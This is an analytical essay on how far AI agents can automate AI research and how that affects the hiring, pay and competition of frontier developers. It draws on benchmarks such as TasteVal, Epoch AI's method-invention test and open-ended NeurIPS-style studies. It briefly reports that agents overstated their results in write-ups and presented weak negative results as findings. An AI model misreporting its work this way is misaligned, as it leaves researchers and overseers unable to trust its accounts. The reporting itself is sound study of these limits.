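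The 46% is the agents' success rate on tasks researchers chose to delegate, not a share of all research at OpenAI. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail. As agents improve, researchers may also delegate harder work, which would hold the success rate down even while agents do more of the research. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that the September charts also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It added that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more compute, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

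These figures resemble an early stage of the 100-day example. Agents have taken over much of the monitoring and some of the coding, while people still decide what to try and step in when something goes wrong.

### Choosing experiments

Research taste is the skill that developers pay most for. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests part of it separately from coding. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment. It can use up to 40 hours of chip time over five days.

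The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

A model's score is a compute multiplier. If a human expert uses 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the model uses 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

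This seems to leave little for a highly paid researcher to do. By the earlier calculation, someone who made a big developer's compute 1% more productive was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This model more than doubles what a chip achieves, but rivals can rent it too. A researcher is now worth only what she adds to the model's choices, and if it chooses experiments better than she does, she loses the part of her value that came from choosing them.

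Several details of the test favor the people who still hold these jobs. The speed at which models reach good results is improving much faster than the quality of their final results, which has doubled only about every 15 months when measured against the experts'. The best experts also first measured how much a result varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point, so it could mistake a chance gain for a real one.

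Every task also came with a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts had been able to see the score. The test also doesn't measure the ability to choose which problem to work on, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. Forty hours on one chip costs about $100, far less than a frontier experiment that occupies thousands of chips.

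### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether a model can invent a training method. The test case was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave the problem that the technique's human inventors had solved to agents whose models had never seen the solution, and measured how much of the inventors' improvement the agents could match.

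GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of it and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the technique did better but didn't fully match it. This was a single invention, and most human researchers given the same problem would probably not have found it either, but developers pay nine-figure packages for researchers who can do what most can't.

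Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less defined problem. They gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

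The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the human authors', but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward, though they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had warned them about many of the same faults, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

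The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

### Why AI beat experts at one kind of research and failed at another

Part of the difference comes from timing. Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, slightly below the human standard. Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as high. The other two studies might go better if they were repeated with the newest models, but probably not perfectly, since the newer models only partly succeeded at matching the training method.

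The tasks also reward different things. A model can do well on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks by trying sensible variations, measuring the results and keeping the changes that help. They examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with an essential component that was new to the literature. Human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a component in some important way. The test therefore shows that AI can match experts at research that doesn't need invention.

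*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. Its example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024 a human researcher contributed Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's weights, which cut the training time by 21%. AI has made useful contributions to similar problems. One system improved a piece of chip software used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version, though experts said its strategy resembled the best human ones, "but executed better".

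A developer that finds a hundred shallow improvements may gain more than one that makes a single discovery, and AI can search for them around the clock at low cost. But these improvements run out unless somebody has a deeper idea that makes new ones possible.

| Work tested | What AI largely took over | What still needed people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's everyday research tasks | Watching training runs, and nearly half of delegated tasks of two to four hours | Assigning the work, rescuing long tasks, most of the code for serving models |
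| Improving a known score | Choosing the next experiment | Choosing the problem, checking that a gain is real |
| Inventing a training method | Running its own experiments | The new idea, and an honest account of the results |
| Answering an open research question | All the engineering | Judging whether the evidence is good enough, and abandoning an approach that has failed |

### Are developers hiring fewer juniors and paying leaders more?

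If directing research is becoming the bottleneck, developers should be paying more for people who can do it and hiring fewer junior researchers, whose usual tasks agents are learning to do. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They want companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, because the existing totals don't separate researchers from other staff. Growth that fast doesn't suggest developers had stopped hiring junior researchers, but most of it happened before agents could do much research.

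Meta's actions in 2026 look most like the predicted pattern. The company laid off staff, then gave senior engineers large share grants to keep them. But the grants could have been an attempt to limit the damage from the layoffs.

High pay for leaders is weak evidence too, because Meta made its largest known offers in the summer of 2025, when AI agents did far less of the research.

Spending on agents may be a better sign. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, according to OpenAI, and Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 for the typical researcher and nearly $6 million for the heaviest users. OpenAI presumably pays less than list prices, but even at those prices, the typical researcher's agents cost about half as much as Anthropic spends on an average employee. A manager might well prefer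 to give an experienced researcher that budget rather than hire a junior colleague.

A company that has agents run its small experiments for several years could end up short of research leaders. Researchers learn to judge large experiments by running small ones and seeing what goes wrong. If agents do this work, fewer people will get that practice, and those who already have it will become more expensive to employ until AI can replace them as well.

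### What a rival gains most from at each stage

The value of hiring someone else's researchers depends on how far automation has gone. Automation can be divided into three stages, though one company could be at different stages in different kinds of research.

When AI works as an assistant, people choose the problems and the experiments, and AI speeds up the coding. Every developer can rent or build a good coding agent, so agents give none of them much of an edge. A rival that already has plenty of chips gains most from hiring researchers, as Meta probably did when it hired people who had built reasoning models. All the methods of hiring and keeping researchers make sense at this stage, from license-and-hire deals to garden leave.

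When AI does most research under human direction, a rival gains most from more compute. Research labor is then plentiful, so a shortage of chips holds up experiments unless labor can easily substitute for compute. One director can supervise many projects, so a company needs fewer directors, and every frontier developer already has some.

A research director could still be worth more than anyone is today, because she would control more compute. Hoarding researchers might also make more sense, because so few people would still have better judgment than the best model that a leading lab could afford to hire them all. Buying a team of 150 engineers would make less sense.

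Tacit knowledge would also lose some of its value at this stage, because agents can write a report on every experiment, including the failures. The company's files would then hold much of what only researchers used to know, and a researcher who left would take a smaller part of it with her. But someone who stole the files could take in an afternoon what a rival would otherwise have to hire a dozen people to learn, so employers would probably spend more on security and lawsuits and less on retention bonuses.

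If AI did all the research, a rival without a model that capable would gain most from access to one. The weights would give it a complete research staff, and it could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed. If the rival already had an equally good model, it would gain most from more compute.

Small differences between models could matter a lot. If the three-month doubling that Jaffe and Sherburn measured also held for frontier research, a model six months behind the leader's would get only a quarter as much from the same chips. A leader can also use its best model internally before releasing it, which The Rundown AI sees as a large competitive advantage. Noncompetes and work visas would hardly affect who was ahead. The employees who mattered most would be those with access to the weights, mainly because they could leak them.

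Frontier developers are now somewhere between the first two stages. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips. Their rough estimate of the current effect is 9%, and they think it is rising.

That calculation leaves out AI getting better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added this and found that progress could keep accelerating on its own under most of the assumptions they tried, but only if AI directed all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen only under favorable assumptions, and it would fail completely once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Frontier developers probably already spend more than that on experiments. Reaching the second stage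 therefore doesn't guarantee a quick move to the third, and people could remain the bottleneck for some time.

### Will people stay decisive?

Experts disagree about how far the automation of AI research will go. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes some observers who think full automation is coming and others who see today's agents as one more useful tool.

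The first group points to the speed of progress. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that AI already automates a major component of the work. It cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The figure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported in November that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Developers have since replaced the models behind the agents' failures in July.

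Skeptics answer that most of these measurements cover tasks with a checkable result. Kirgis and colleagues make this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and their two rejected papers support it. A November 2026 test of newer models also supports it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. OpenAI has a strong incentive to promote its agents, but it too describes people as "still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen.

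Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI can learn to choose problems as well as it has learned to choose experiments. Developers train models by scoring what they do, and an experiment produces a score within hours. A research direction may take a year to show results, and even then nobody knows what the alternatives would have achieved, so choosing directions is slow to teach. But people learn from the same slow feedback and see only a few large projects in a career, while a developer could train a model on the records of thousands. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that developers haven't yet tried to train models for research taste directly, so the rapid improvement they measured may be a side effect of making models better in general.

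The skeptics seem right about current models, but the models are improving so quickly that it is risky to assume the skeptics will be right for long. This matters in pay negotiations. Meta's reported offer to Andrew Tulloch in 2025 covered at least six years. Unless most of the money depends on results, an employer that signs such a contract is betting that its researcher's judgment will still be worth more than a model's in 2031. A developer that expects to automate research sooner should prefer to pay a lot for a year or two, and a researcher who expects the same should ask for the money early.
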